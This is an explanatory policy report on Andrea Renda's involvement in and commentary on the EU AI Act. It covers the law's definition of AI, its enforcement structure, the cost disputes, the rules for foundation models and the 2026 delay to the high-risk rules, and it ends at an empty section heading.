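# Andrea Renda's public commentary on the EU AI Act, 2021–2024

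## Renda's part in the AI Act debate

Andrea Renda is a researcher at the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a think tank in Brussels. Between 2021 and 2024 he commented publicly on the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, while EU lawmakers negotiated it. He also sat on the expert group on AI that the European Commission set up in 2018, led a study that the Commission ordered to support its proposal for the Act, and advised policymakers once the negotiations began. Because he took part in the process, his comments are better informed than most but also harder to take at face value.

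### The law under negotiation

The AI Act sorts AI systems by the harm their use could do. It bans a few practices, and cep's *EU AI Act* gives as examples social scoring and manipulative techniques, such as those in children's toys (cep is a different think tank from CEPS). Makers of high-risk systems, such as those used in critical infrastructure, hiring or medical devices, must meet requirements on data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. A lower-risk tier has only transparency requirements, such as labelling artificially generated content. The Act leaves most other software, such as spam filters, largely unregulated.

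The AI Act places most duties on the provider, the firm that develops a system and puts it on the market, and fewer on the deployer, the organisation that uses it. The final text also has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, large models that other firms can adapt to many uses. In 2023 most people in the debate called these foundation models. Extra duties apply to the most capable of them because they could cause large-scale harm, which the Act calls systemic risk. An AI Office inside the Commission oversees these models, and a board of national representatives advises and coordinates, as Social Europe's *The AI Act* explains.

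Three institutions made the law. The Commission drafts EU legislation. The European Parliament, which voters elect, and the Council, where national governments sit, each amend the draft and must then agree on one text. They usually do so in trilogues, closed negotiations that the Commission also attends. The main dates, most of them from the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, are these:

- 21 April 2021: the Commission proposes the Act.
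- 6 December 2022: the Council adopts its position.
- 11 May 2023: two committees of the Parliament agree on their text, which adds duties for providers of foundation models. Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* (2023) called this perhaps the most significant change to the draft. The full Parliament adopts its position in June.
- 9 December 2023: negotiators reach a provisional deal after three days of talks.
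- 13 March 2024: the Parliament approves the final text, and the Council follows on 21 May.
- 1 August 2024: the Act enters into force.

### Expert, contractor and adviser

Renda first became involved as an academic member of the Commission's high-level expert group on AI, three years before the Commission proposed the Act in 2021. The Commission asked the group for ethics guidelines and advice on investment policy. According to EUobserver's *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022), 26 of the 56 members represented business, 21 were academics, six came from civil society and three from public agencies. The group recommended seven requirements for AI systems, such as safety, transparency and non-discrimination, and the Commission included five of them in its proposal. In a footnote, the Commission dismissed environmental and social well-being as "too vague for a legal act".

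The European Commission credits the group's guidelines with contributing to the EU's approach, but the Act did not follow the group on everything. Thomas Metzinger, a German ethicist who led the group's work on prohibited uses, told EUobserver that industry members had threatened to leave if the text called any use of AI "non-negotiable". The group dropped the idea of red lines, but the Act later banned several practices. EUobserver did not report which side Renda took in the dispute.

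His second role was as a contractor. In late 2020, he led a study by CEPS and the consultancies ICF and Wavestone to support the Commission's impact assessment, the official analysis of costs and benefits that accompanies a proposal. It was published as *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021). The team reviewed the evidence of harm from AI and compared the rules of other countries, finding no comprehensive law like the one the EU was planning. They also reviewed 6,667 free-text answers and 408 position papers from a public consultation. They estimated compliance costs by adding up the working time firms would need to meet five requirements, which covered training data, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, and robustness and accuracy.

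Renda's team concluded, among other things, that the risks of AI depend heavily on the context and the specific use, which is also the principle on which the Act rests. The Commission had already suggested a risk-based approach in its White Paper of February 2020, the document on which the consultation sought views, so the principle did not originate with Renda's team. The study gave the Commission evidence and numbers for a design it had largely chosen. According to a legal notice at the front, the views in the study are the authors' alone.

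Much less is public about the third role, his advice during the negotiations. The EU policy news outlet Euractiv reported in 2023 that he had advised EU policymakers, but did not name them. His biography in AI World's *Andrea Renda* lists regular advice to the Commission and the Parliament, a seat on the advisory board of the Parliament's science and technology panel, and a one-year appointment in 2023 to advise the Commission's industry department. None of these advisory posts would have given him a vote on the text. He was a senior research fellow at CEPS for most of the period and became its Director of Research on 1 November 2023, about five weeks before the final deal.

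### "The man behind the AI Act"

The most prominent item in Renda's press record is a 27-minute interview on Euractiv's technology podcast, released on 30 June 2023 as *The man behind the AI Act*. The podcast's editors wrote in the description at *The Tech Brief* that he had worked on the Act "since its conception" and was taking part in EU-US discussions on an AI code of conduct. They listed the interview's subjects as the main challenge facing the law, points that negotiators could improve during the trilogues, and technological trends that policymakers should keep in mind.

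The Parliament had settled its position about two weeks earlier and the trilogues were just starting, so negotiators could still adopt improvements suggested in public. Neither the podcast's page nor its listing in the Metacast app has a transcript. The description lists Renda's topics but doesn't include his answers or say which challenge he considered the main one.

Some of his thinking from the same month appears in writing in the abstract of a talk he gave on 15 June 2023 at the conference of GARR, Italy's research and education network. According to GARR's *Andrea Renda* (2023), the talk would describe a debate that had moved from a stark contrast between supporters of innovation and advocates of rigid legal control towards agreement that at least some high-risk uses need rules. According to the abstract, foundation models sped up the process. The abstract comes from a conference programme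 and is not a summary of the podcast.

The title is wrong if it means that Renda wrote the law. Gabriele Mazzini, a Commission official, has the best claim to having written it. IESE Insight, a publication of the Spanish business school IESE, reports that he returned to Europe in 2017 to work on emerging technologies and later led the drafting of the AI regulation at the Commission. *The inside story of the EU's AI Act*, an interview on the website of the education investor Brighteye, calls him "the person that wrote it".

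Even that is too simple, because two other institutions amended the law for more than two years. The duties for foundation models, for example, were added after Mazzini's draft. In the Parliament, Dragoș Tudorache and Brando Benifei jointly steered the draft law through as co-rapporteurs. Euractiv introduced Benifei in another episode of the same podcast, *The Tech Brief*, as one of the lawmakers "spearheading the file", which describes his role more accurately than "the man behind the AI Act" describes Renda's.

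Renda's own biography, on GARR's speaker page, describes him more modestly as lead author of the impact study of the AI Act. Without the words "impact study", this description becomes the title Euractiv gave him. "Impact study" could also be confused with the impact assessment, which is the Commission's document. Renda's team wrote the study that supported it.

### The rest of the public record

Apart from the podcast, there is little press comment by Renda from these years. The only publicly accessible news article that quotes him is the EUobserver piece, available in a reposted copy dated 11 April 2022. In it he answers questions about his independence and does not discuss the content of the Act. No quotation from him about the Act has turned up in Politico Europe or Science|Business, which closely follow EU technology and research policy, though they may have quoted him.

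No newspaper op-ed by Renda has turned up. The closest thing is *What's in a name?*, a short CEPS paper of 22 February 2023 in which he and the policy researcher Alex Engler argued for a broad legal definition of AI and a largely autonomous AI Office. A Brussels policy site carried their summary under the heading "Opinion & Analysis", which makes it look like press commentary. But the paper is a think-tank publication, written with more time than a remark to a journalist allows and for a narrower audience.

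The accessible quotations from Renda about the Act itself come from later. In August 2025, a year after the Act entered into force, he called it "a very difficult piece of legislation" on a podcast of the Spanish research foundation Funcas. According to Funcas' write-up, *Europe's AI moment* (2025), he also warned against overestimating its immediate impact. These remarks are evidence of his later view, but not of what he told reporters in 2023, when the text could still change.

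Papers from Renda's own institute best document his views during the negotiations, and his most prominent press interview from those years exists only as audio.

### An adviser who judges the law

Brussels experts commonly help to shape a law and then comment on it, since the people who know a draft well enough to explain it are often those who worked on it. Renda's closeness to the AI Act makes him a good source on matters of fact, such as how the text works or where negotiators disagree. It is less helpful when he judges whether the law is sensible or affordable, because he is partly judging his own work.

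A 2021 dispute over the Act's costs illustrates the problem. In July, Benjamin Mueller, an analyst at the Center for Data Innovation, another think tank, estimated in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021) that the Act would cost €31 billion over five years and predicted that AI investment would fall by almost 20%. His figures made headlines. CEPS replied on 24 September with *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021). The reply has no by-line, so it is not Renda's personal statement, but it defends the study he led.

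CEPS complained that Mueller had taken the 17% compliance cost from its study and apparently multiplied it by all expected AI investment in Europe. The main duties apply only to high-risk systems, which the study assumed to be 10% of the total. That assumption alone reduces Mueller's €31 billion to about €3 billion. CEPS added that the 17% applies only to firms that don't already meet any of the requirements, and that many firms check the accuracy of their systems anyway. It also objected to his treatment of whole sectors as high-risk. In education, for example, the proposal covered only systems that assess students or determine access to a course.

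CEPS was right about the reach of the law, as the text of the proposal shows. Its objection about small firms is weaker. Mueller had written that a small business might pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product. CEPS called this too high, but its own estimate was €193,000 to €330,000 to set up a quality management system (the internal procedures by which a firm controls its product) plus €71,400 a year to maintain it. The highest setup cost plus one year of maintenance comes to €401,400. CEPS could fairly say that only a firm with no such system would pay the full amount.

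The 10% share is even less certain. CEPS pointed out that the Commission expected 5% to 15%, but the Commission's assessment drew on the CEPS study, so their agreement is weak confirmation. CEPS conceded that other researchers could reasonably challenge the assumption. It can't yet be tested against experience, because in June 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for those built into products, according to the Council of the EU.

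Critics have also questioned Renda's independence from technology companies. He held a Google-funded chair at the College of Europe from 2017 to 2020, throughout his time on the expert group. Google, Facebook and Microsoft each paid €15,000 a year to be corporate members of CEPS, and all three belonged to a CEPS task force on AI that Renda chaired. He told EUobserver that neither post had interfered with his work in the group, that Google had played no part in his selection, and that "I really do not take sides with any private or public power". The Commission refused to release the experts' declarations of independence, saying they contained personal data, so outsiders could not check what he or the other experts had disclosed.

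In the same article, Mohamed Abdalla, a University of Toronto researcher who has studied lobbying by large technology firms, argued that company money can skew the debate without changing anybody's mind. Academics who dislike the companies tend not to apply for posts the companies fund, he said, so the debate has too many friendly voices, even if each is sincere. That may well be true of the expert group as a whole, but it is weak evidence about any one member. A better test in Renda's case is what he asked for, and a broad definition of AI with a strong office to apply it would not obviously benefit Google.

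## How broad the law should be and who should enforce it

In February 2023, a few months before the trilogues, EU lawmakers still disagreed about what counts as AI. The Commission had proposed a broad definition, and the Parliament was leaning towards another, used by the US standards agency NIST. The Council wanted to cover only systems that have "elements of autonomy" and "infer" how to complete a task instead of following step-by-step rules. Renda and Engler thought this could limit the law to machine learning (in which software works out its own rules from data) and similar methods.

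*What's in a name?* proposed a definition of AI broad enough to cover every technique. The definition depends on the other half of the plan, an AI Office that could adapt the law to each sector and use. Without that office, the law would put unsuitable duties on simple software.

### Why they wanted a broad definition

Renda and Engler's main reason was that simple techniques can also do serious harm. A person rejected by a basic formula knows no more about why than a person rejected by a neural network, unless the firm explains the decision. A mistake in personal data can hurt people in even the simplest automated process, and documented cases of racial and gender bias in software go back to the 1970s. They accepted that complex algorithms might cause such problems more often or make them harder to correct.

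They also expected firms to exploit a narrow definition of AI. A developer could train a machine-learning model, rewrite the result as ordinary code and claim that the law no longer applied, or choose a less accurate method to avoid the rules. Many products mix machine learning with hand-written rules, so their providers would have to work out which parts the law covered. If a new technique fell outside a narrow definition, lawmakers might need years to amend the Act. The Commission's draft listed techniques in an annex, which the Commission could update much faster.

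Finally, a broad definition would match the one used by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and so make it easier to work with regulators elsewhere.

### An example: ranking job applicants

Suppose a firm sells recruiters a program that gives applicants 5 points for a degree and 2 for each year of relevant experience, and subtracts 10 for a career break of more than a year. An applicant with a degree and eight years' experience scores 21. An applicant with the same degree and experience who took 18 months off to look after a child scores 11 and may not get an interview.

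As Renda and Engler read the Council's definition, this program is not AI, because a person chose the points and the program infers nothing. Its provider therefore has no duties under the Act. If software had worked out the points from past hiring decisions, the Act would apply, even if the points were the same and the applicant was still rejected.

Under a broad definition, both versions are AI. That alone creates few duties, but the European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example of a high-risk use, so the provider would have to meet all the requirements for high-risk systems. Some of these, such as the rules on training data, make little sense for a formula that nobody trained. It would still be sensible to test the formula for discrimination and let a recruiter overrule the ranking.

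Renda and Engler complained that every high-risk system faced "a full menu of regulatory requirements", whatever its actual risks. They wanted the AI Office to work with sector regulators and outside experts to decide which techniques and applications are high-risk in each context, and to help adjust the requirements. For a simple points formula, for example, the office might drop the data rules and keep the test for bias, rather than apply every requirement it would apply to a neural network.

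But their solution makes the choice of technique relevant again. If the office treated hand-written formulas more leniently, providers would have a reason to prefer them. The advantage is that the office could correct such a mistake in one sector without reopening the whole law.

### The case for a narrower definition

The strongest argument for a narrower definition is that companies rely heavily on simple formulas. Under a broad definition, many spreadsheets and ordinary programs could count as AI systems, and somebody would have to check each one, even if the law imposed no duties on most of them. A definition that clearly excludes plain software spares its makers that work and gives them legal certainty. Simple formulas are also easier to inspect. A regulator who obtains the formula can immediately see that a career break lowers the score by 10 points, even though the applicant can't.

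Renda and Engler answered the charge of over-regulation by saying that most systems that count as AI would face no requirements anyway. They said the annex of techniques and the risk classification would both filter systems out, and the Commission expected fewer than 10% of systems to be high-risk. But they also argued that the law should leave out no technique, in which case the annex can't filter out much and the risk classification has to do nearly all the filtering. It exempts the maker of a spam filter or a sales forecast, but not the maker of the points formula for hiring, because hiring is on the high-risk list. For simple software in sensitive uses, their answer depends entirely on the AI Office.

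Renda and Engler have the better argument on legal certainty. Firms have to work out whether a use is high-risk whether the definition of AI is broad or narrow, and Renda and Engler admitted that this would often be unclear. A narrow definition also makes firms decide whether the software in each borderline product infers anything, which is another hard question.

### What the final Act says

After the December 2023 deal, SwissCore's *Agreement reached on Artificial Intelligence Act* explained that negotiators had settled on a definition that follows the OECD's approach and separates AI from simpler software. *What is AI?*, by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, quotes the text, which defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with "varying levels of autonomy" and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. The system may, but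 need not, adapt after deployment.

Renda and Engler got a definition that is linked to the OECD and doesn't name any techniques, but its central test is now the Council's verb, "infer". Under that test, the points formula probably counts as AI if software learned the points from past decisions, but probably not if a person chose them. A provider could still try to avoid the law by rewriting a trained model as plain code, as Renda and Engler warned.

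Meinel, Baum and colleagues (2026) argue in *What are AI systems?* that the Act's inference test for what counts as AI remains vague when applied to real examples. The Commission published guidelines on the definition in 2025, but the law firm Linklaters says in its *EU* briefing that they leave "plenty of grey". Linklaters doubts that this matters much in practice, since the sophisticated technology needed for the regulated uses will often clearly be AI. That is a fair point about robot surgery, but software can rank job applicants with a few lines of arithmetic, and such software may not clearly count as AI.

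### Who enforces the Act

The Commission created the AI Office by its own decision on 24 January 2024 (Eunews, 2024), before the Act was final. In *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a note for the European Parliament, Marcelin (2026) calls the resulting system a hybrid. The AI Office alone enforces the rules for general-purpose AI models, while national authorities enforce most of the rules for AI systems, including high-risk ones.

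Each country needs at least two kinds of authority. A notifying authority approves the independent bodies that assess high-risk systems before they go on sale. A market surveillance authority checks systems already on the market, and can demand documents and impose fines. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts supports both the AI Office and the national authorities.

The panel resembles the expert group that Renda and Engler wanted, but the AI Office differs from the one they proposed. Theirs would have been largely autonomous and would have adapted the duties to hiring, health care or border control. The actual office is part of the Commission, and its strongest powers are over general-purpose models, which their paper didn't discuss. If the points formula counts as AI, a national authority supervises its provider.

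Most of the work of turning the high-risk requirements into technical detail went to the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. Renda and Engler had warned against leaving it entirely to them. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published their first standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, only in October 2026. The delay supports the warning, although nobody knows whether an AI Office with the same task would have been quicker.

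In 2026 the EU amended the Act through a law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the AI Office also supervises AI systems whose provider belongs to the same corporate group as the maker of the underlying general-purpose model, as well as AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. The office would supervise a hiring tool that OpenAI sold based on its own model, but a national authority would supervise the same tool if a small firm built it on OpenAI's model. The law makes exceptions for areas with their own supervisors. In the provisional deal of May 2026, these were law enforcement, border management, the courts and financial supervision, according to DLA Piper's *EU bodies reach provisional agreement on AI Act* (2026).

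The Omnibus also lets the Commission limit the Act's requirements for certain products where other EU product law already gives equal protection. This tailoring by sector is closer to what Renda and Engler asked for, but its main purpose is to avoid duplication, and it does not apply to hiring software.

### Staff, skills and money

No press statement by Renda about regulators' staff, skills or funding has been found. In their CEPS paper, he and Engler wrote only that their plan would probably require replacing the board in the original proposal with a better-resourced AI Office.

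Others were blunter in public. Guido Scorza, a board member of Italy's data protection authority, said "We are not ready" at a conference on 4 April 2024 and blamed a lack of money, skills and people, according to IAPP (2024). In May 2025 Kai Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament, said that "most member states are almost broke" and were losing technical experts to companies that pay far more. He expected authorities to need at least two or three years to build capacity, according to Riley (2025), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Hampered By Lack of Funding, Expertise*.

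The AI Office has grown since then. Axel Voss, a German member of the Parliament who had worked on the law, wrote in *Getting serious about AI rules* (2024), an op-ed first published in Euractiv, that the office had about 85 staff in December 2024, of whom only about 30 worked on implementing the Act. He noted that Britain's AI Safety Institute had over 150 people, although it had no law to enforce. In 2026, before its enforcement powers began, the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its safety unit, according to a parliamentary reply quoted in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández). On 31 July, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reported that the office was adding 38 more. If all 38 are in addition to the 140, the total is close to 180, but the Commission has not confirmed that figure.

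That is roughly double the 2024 figure, but less than critics wanted. Voss had asked for more than 200 people by the end of 2025 in just two of the office's units. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 by 2030 for general-purpose models alone, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The Omnibus says the Commission should give the office adequate resources, including enough permanent experts, but leaves the amount to the normal EU budget process.

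The national authorities got off to a worse start. Governments had to name them by 2 August 2025, but the study *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that most were behind schedule a week before the deadline. In March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points covered only eight of the 27 member states, according to Marcelin. A month later Cullen International (2026), a regulatory research firm, surveyed 19 countries and found that only a few had named their authorities.

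The situation had improved by September, when Cabas Arráiz (2026), in *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?*, counted 41 market surveillance authorities in the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Among EU countries, he classed only Bulgaria's arrangements as undefined. His count includes authorities that the Commission's lists don't yet show, which partly explains the gap between his figures and the official ones. His count may also be too high, because he includes Austria among the countries with a central AI authority, while in June the tracker at artificialintelligenceact.eu (2026) still listed Austria as not having appointed its authorities.

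A country can name an authority to enforce the AI Act without giving it the money or experts it needs. The Blavatnik School of Government's *The AI Act's enforcement gap* describes how Poland planned a new AI regulator, but after pressure on the budget its government moved the unit responsible for daily enforcement into a ministry. Many other countries rely on existing sector regulators. The Centre for European Reform expected these regulators to struggle to learn about AI and sometimes make poor decisions as a result. Renda and Engler's plan would have let them draw on a shared pool of experts in Brussels, but it would also have needed a much larger AI Office to work through every high-risk use.

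### The delay to the high-risk rules

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems such as hiring software, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. These dates are final. The Omnibus that set them took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

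The preamble to the EU's amending law largely confirms the worry about capacity. According to the preamble, compliance was harder than expected because standards were late and national authorities and assessment systems were set up late. The New York Times also found that fears about competitiveness had slowed the Act, as summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the EU merely bought itself time. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". She is too dismissive of the relief for small firms and regulated products, but right about the points formula. If the formula counts as AI, its provider will face much the same requirements in December 2027 as it would have in 2026.

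The Omnibus did not delay the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models, which began on 2 August 2026. By November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). In an open letter that month, civil society groups and researchers urged the EU to build the capacity to check what such companies report about their own models.

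## Rules for foundation models

The Commission's 2021 proposal based its heavier duties on a system's intended purpose. Software intended for ranking job applicants, for example, was high-risk. But a foundation model has no single purpose. It can summarise contracts, write code or rank applicants, and its developer may not know which a customer has in mind. Under the proposal, a model without an intended purpose could not be high-risk. Engler and Renda (2022) pointed out in *Reconciling the AI Value Chain with the EU’s Artificial Intelligence Act* that its developer would therefore "usually, perhaps almost always" escape the law. The duties would fall on whichever firm gave the model a high-risk use.

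Engler and Renda's CEPS paper is the best record of Renda's views on foundation models during the negotiations. They published it on 30 September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. No press quotation from Renda on the subject in those years has turned up.

### How firms share the work

The proposal was based on a simple AI value chain, in which one firm builds a system and another uses it. Engler and Renda described seven arrangements. A company may build a system for itself, hire a contractor to build it, or buy access to a finished one. It may buy software that trains a model on the buyer's own data, or a product that keeps learning in use. It may also train someone else's model further, or combine several models into one product.

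Some of these arrangements leave nobody able to check the whole system. When an American college buys software to help set tuition fees, for example, the vendor never sees the college's data and the college has little access to the vendor's code. Others create loopholes. A contractor that builds a fraud detector for a bank would not count as the system's provider, because the bank puts it into use. Developers therefore had a reason to work as contractors instead of selling software.

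To divide the duties, the paper used the legal scholar Guido Calabresi's idea of putting responsibility on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can most effectively spot a risk and reduce it. But one firm may be best at spotting a risk and another at reducing it.

### An example: screening CVs with another company's model

Suppose a recruitment firm pays for access to a large language model. It fine-tunes the model (trains it further) on old CVs and its clients' hiring decisions, then sells a tool that scores applicants. A client notices that applicants with a career break get low scores.

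The bias could come from the clients' past decisions, which the recruitment firm can inspect, or from the model's original training data, which only the developer can inspect. Much also depends on whether the firm has its own copy of the model or uses an API, which gives it online access to a model that stays on the developer's computers.

| | What it knows | What it can test |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The original training data and the model's design | The model's general behaviour, but not its scores for these jobs |
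| Recruitment firm using an API | Its own CVs, the jobs and the scores | How the scores change when a CV changes |
| Recruitment firm with a copy of the model | The same | The scores and the model's inner workings |

The firm could test the model through the API by taking 1,000 CVs, making a second version of each that differs only in the career break, and comparing the scores for 50 jobs. That takes 100,000 requests, and the firm would have to repeat the test whenever the developer changed the model. Engler and Renda warned that API customers pay by the amount of data and may face limits on requests, though cost matters less here because CVs are short. The bigger problem is that the firm can't look inside the model, so the test can reveal a penalty for career breaks without showing what causes it.

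Under the 2021 proposal, the recruitment firm alone would have had to show that the tool met the high-risk requirements, and the developer would have had no obligations to the firm.

### What Engler and Renda proposed

Engler and Renda still wanted the main responsibility to stay with the recruitment firm, since only the firm knows what the tool is for. In May 2022, France, which then chaired the Council, had proposed applying many of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems themselves. Engler and Renda objected that a developer could not foresee every use, and that assessing each use separately might be impossible.

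They preferred "soft commitments". Developers would state which uses they intended and which they considered unsafe, and could sign a voluntary code of conduct on helping customers comply. Open-source models, which anyone can download, would be exempt until someone used them for a regulated purpose. For high-risk uses, the law would discourage API access without banning it. Lawmakers could either require developers to work with their customers, even after the product was on the market, or encourage developers to hand over the model with thorough documentation.

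Open Future's *CEPS paper on reconciling the AI value chain with the AI Act* (2022) summarised the plan as soft commitments plus an open-source exemption. This summary leaves out compulsory cooperation, which would have helped the recruitment firm most. A small firm has little bargaining power over a large developer, and a voluntary code doesn't give it any more. Handing over the model also has a drawback, because a developer can cut off an API customer who misuses the model but can't take back a copy.

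Engler later argued for handing over models in an article he wrote without Renda, *To Regulate General Purpose AI, Make the Model Move* (Engler, 2022). He accused the EU of "tunnel vision" for focusing on a new type of model rather than on how high-risk systems reach users.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, helped fund the CEPS paper. A year later the institute was campaigning against exempting foundation models, so the paper's preference for voluntary commitments was not simply the institute's position.

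### The dispute of November 2023

ChatGPT made the gap in the proposal much harder to ignore. In February 2023, Helberger and Diakopoulos (2023) argued in *ChatGPT and the AI Act* that the law's risk-based approach was too limited for such systems. In June, the Parliament added binding duties for foundation models. Fleming-Jones (2023) reported in *EU AI Act trilogue to wrangle foundation models, governance issues* that the Parliament's co-rapporteur, Dragoș Tudorache, named the models in October as one of three remaining obstacles to a deal.

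In November, France, Germany and Italy came out against the Parliament's approach. Their joint paper called for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", according to Digital Watch's *Germany, France, and Italy reach consensus on AI Act with mandatory self-regulation*. They argued that the risk lies in the application, not the technology. The CV tool illustrates their case well, because the language model harms no applicant until somebody uses it to score people, and rules on the model itself would also burden its many harmless uses. The legal scholar Philipp Hacker and his co-authors had also argued for focusing on high-risk applications instead of the underlying model. Kelly's *European AI startups risk being “regulated out of existence”* reported that the industry association DigitalEurope wanted the Act to keep its original focus on high-risk uses.

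The Future of Life Institute's *Protect the EU AI Act* suggested that the three governments wanted to protect European developers such as Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha. It said their plan would exempt foundation models entirely, which was unfair because the plan called for mandatory codes. Its stronger point was that companies such as OpenAI charge for access to their models, so the models are already products.

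The best argument for binding duties came from Italian scientists in their open letter of 26 November 2023, *Lettera aperta della comunità scientifica per la regolamentazione dei modelli generativi*. Without rules for developers, they wrote, small European firms would bear all the responsibility for complying with the Act but have no control over the models inside their products. The recruitment firm faces this same problem, which Engler and Renda had described 14 months earlier. But the scientists wanted a firmer remedy than Engler and Renda did, and argued that codes without penalties would not be enough.

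No source shows which side Renda took. In the same month, Balland and Renda (2023) called for more European investment in AI in *Forge Ahead or Fall Behind* and wrote that "Regulating is not enough", but people on either side could have agreed with that.

### The two-tier compromise

In an interview with Table.Media on 24 November, Daniel Privitera, head of the Center for AI Risks and Impacts, argued for a middle position that would limit strict rules to the strongest models. The December deal was similar, setting basic duties for all general-purpose AI models and further duties for those with systemic risk.

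Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, inform the firms that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Open-source providers are exempt from the first two duties unless their model poses systemic risk. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

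The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common estimate of the number of calculations is six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) times the number of tokens (the pieces of text it learns from). By that estimate, training on 10 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10²⁴ calculations for a model with 100 billion parameters, which is below the threshold, and 1.2 × 10²⁵ for one with 200 billion, which is above it. The provider of a model above the threshold can argue that it does not pose systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing such risk.

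The threshold is easy to check, but it measures the compute used in training, not harm. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in October that the Commission's research arm had published six studies on topics including how to count training compute and where to set the threshold for systemic risk, so the rule is evidently still open to revision.

For the recruitment firm, the basic tier matters more. The developer now has to explain what its model can and can't do. The Act also requires the two firms to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the recruitment firm needs to meet its high-risk duties, although those duties start only in December 2027. This is close to the compulsory cooperation that Engler and Renda had offered as an option. In other respects the Act went further than they had proposed. It imposes binding duties where they had suggested a voluntary code, and it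 gives open source only a partial exemption. It does not include their recommendation to discourage API access.

Fine-tuning also won't normally make the recruitment firm responsible for the underlying model. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, that happens only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the original training compute.

Before the deal, *EU risks under-regulating generative AI*, from the consumer group BEUC, warned that a tiered system might impose adequate rules only on systems from very large companies, leaving many others with weak transparency duties. That describes the lower tier fairly well, but the warning matters less for hiring tools, which are high-risk whatever the size of the model behind them.

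Other critics object to having a separate regime for these models at all. *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (2025), from CERRE, another Brussels think tank, argues that it ties the law to one kind of technology. In the CV example, however, the regime gives the recruitment firm information that it could not get from rules on applications alone. In *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (2024), Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter welcome the move towards anticipating problems but doubt that the rules are enforceable.

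### How the code of practice works

The Act leaves much of the detail to a code of practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. This code is separate from the EU-US code of conduct that Renda was helping to discuss in 2023. Signing is voluntary, but the duties it covers apply to companies whether or not they sign. Signatories have a recognised way to show that they comply, while companies that refuse, as Meta did, have to show it by other means.

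The code has three chapters. The first, on transparency, includes a standard form for documenting a model, and the second covers copyright. The third, on safety and security, applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. They must decide in advance how much risk they will accept, test the model against those limits and report the results to the AI Office. The office has been able to enforce the underlying duties since August 2026.

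The safety chapter requires its signatories to assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Unfair scoring of job applicants is not on the list. Engler and Renda had wanted a code that helped customers comply with the Act. The transparency chapter partly does this, while the safety chapter covers dangers their paper hardly discussed.

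### Renda's later judgement

In January 2025, before the code was finished, Renda and four colleagues completed *Generative AI and foundation models in the EU* (Balland, Grabova and colleagues, 2025), a CEPS study for the European Economic and Social Committee, a body of employers, unions and civil society groups that advises the EU. The study listed the EU's willingness to legislate among its strengths and its regulatory burdens among its weaknesses. The study's recommendations neither endorsed nor rejected the two tiers.

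Renda and four co-authors asked the Commission to consider delaying parts of the Act until technical standards were ready, and wanted the law to define open-source software. They also called for AI safety institutes to develop standards and tests, and advised the Committee to support flexible tools such as the code of practice. The recommendations drew partly on four interviews and a roundtable, which is a small base of evidence. Because the work was written jointly, it is impossible to say which ideas were Renda's.

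The study reported that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained a leading model with perhaps one-fiftieth of the usual computing power. Its recommendations do not cover what this implies for the compute threshold. If savings on that scale are possible, a model trained with only 2 × 10²³ calculations could be as capable as one at the threshold. The Commission would then have to identify dangerous models individually, which takes more expertise than checking how much computing power was used.

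In August 2025 Renda told Funcas that regulation does not kill innovation "when it's properly written". In his introduction to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report for Italy's communications regulator, AGCOM, he wrote that the original Act had put responsibility on "the least informed party", as his 2022 paper had shown, and that ChatGPT confirmed the need for a much more structural change. The paper did make that diagnosis, but its main remedy for developers was soft commitments, so by 2026 he saw a need for more far-reaching change than he and Engler had proposed.

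He also criticized how the new rules were made, writing that they emerged from the trilogue in "total absence of public consultation or input from experts". That is hard to reconcile with Euractiv's statement that he advised policymakers during the negotiations, though he may have meant that there was no formal consultation on the compromise. In the same introduction he called the code of practice "laborious": more than a thousand people took part, but about a dozen experts wrote the text.

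## Europe's influence abroad and its own AI capacity

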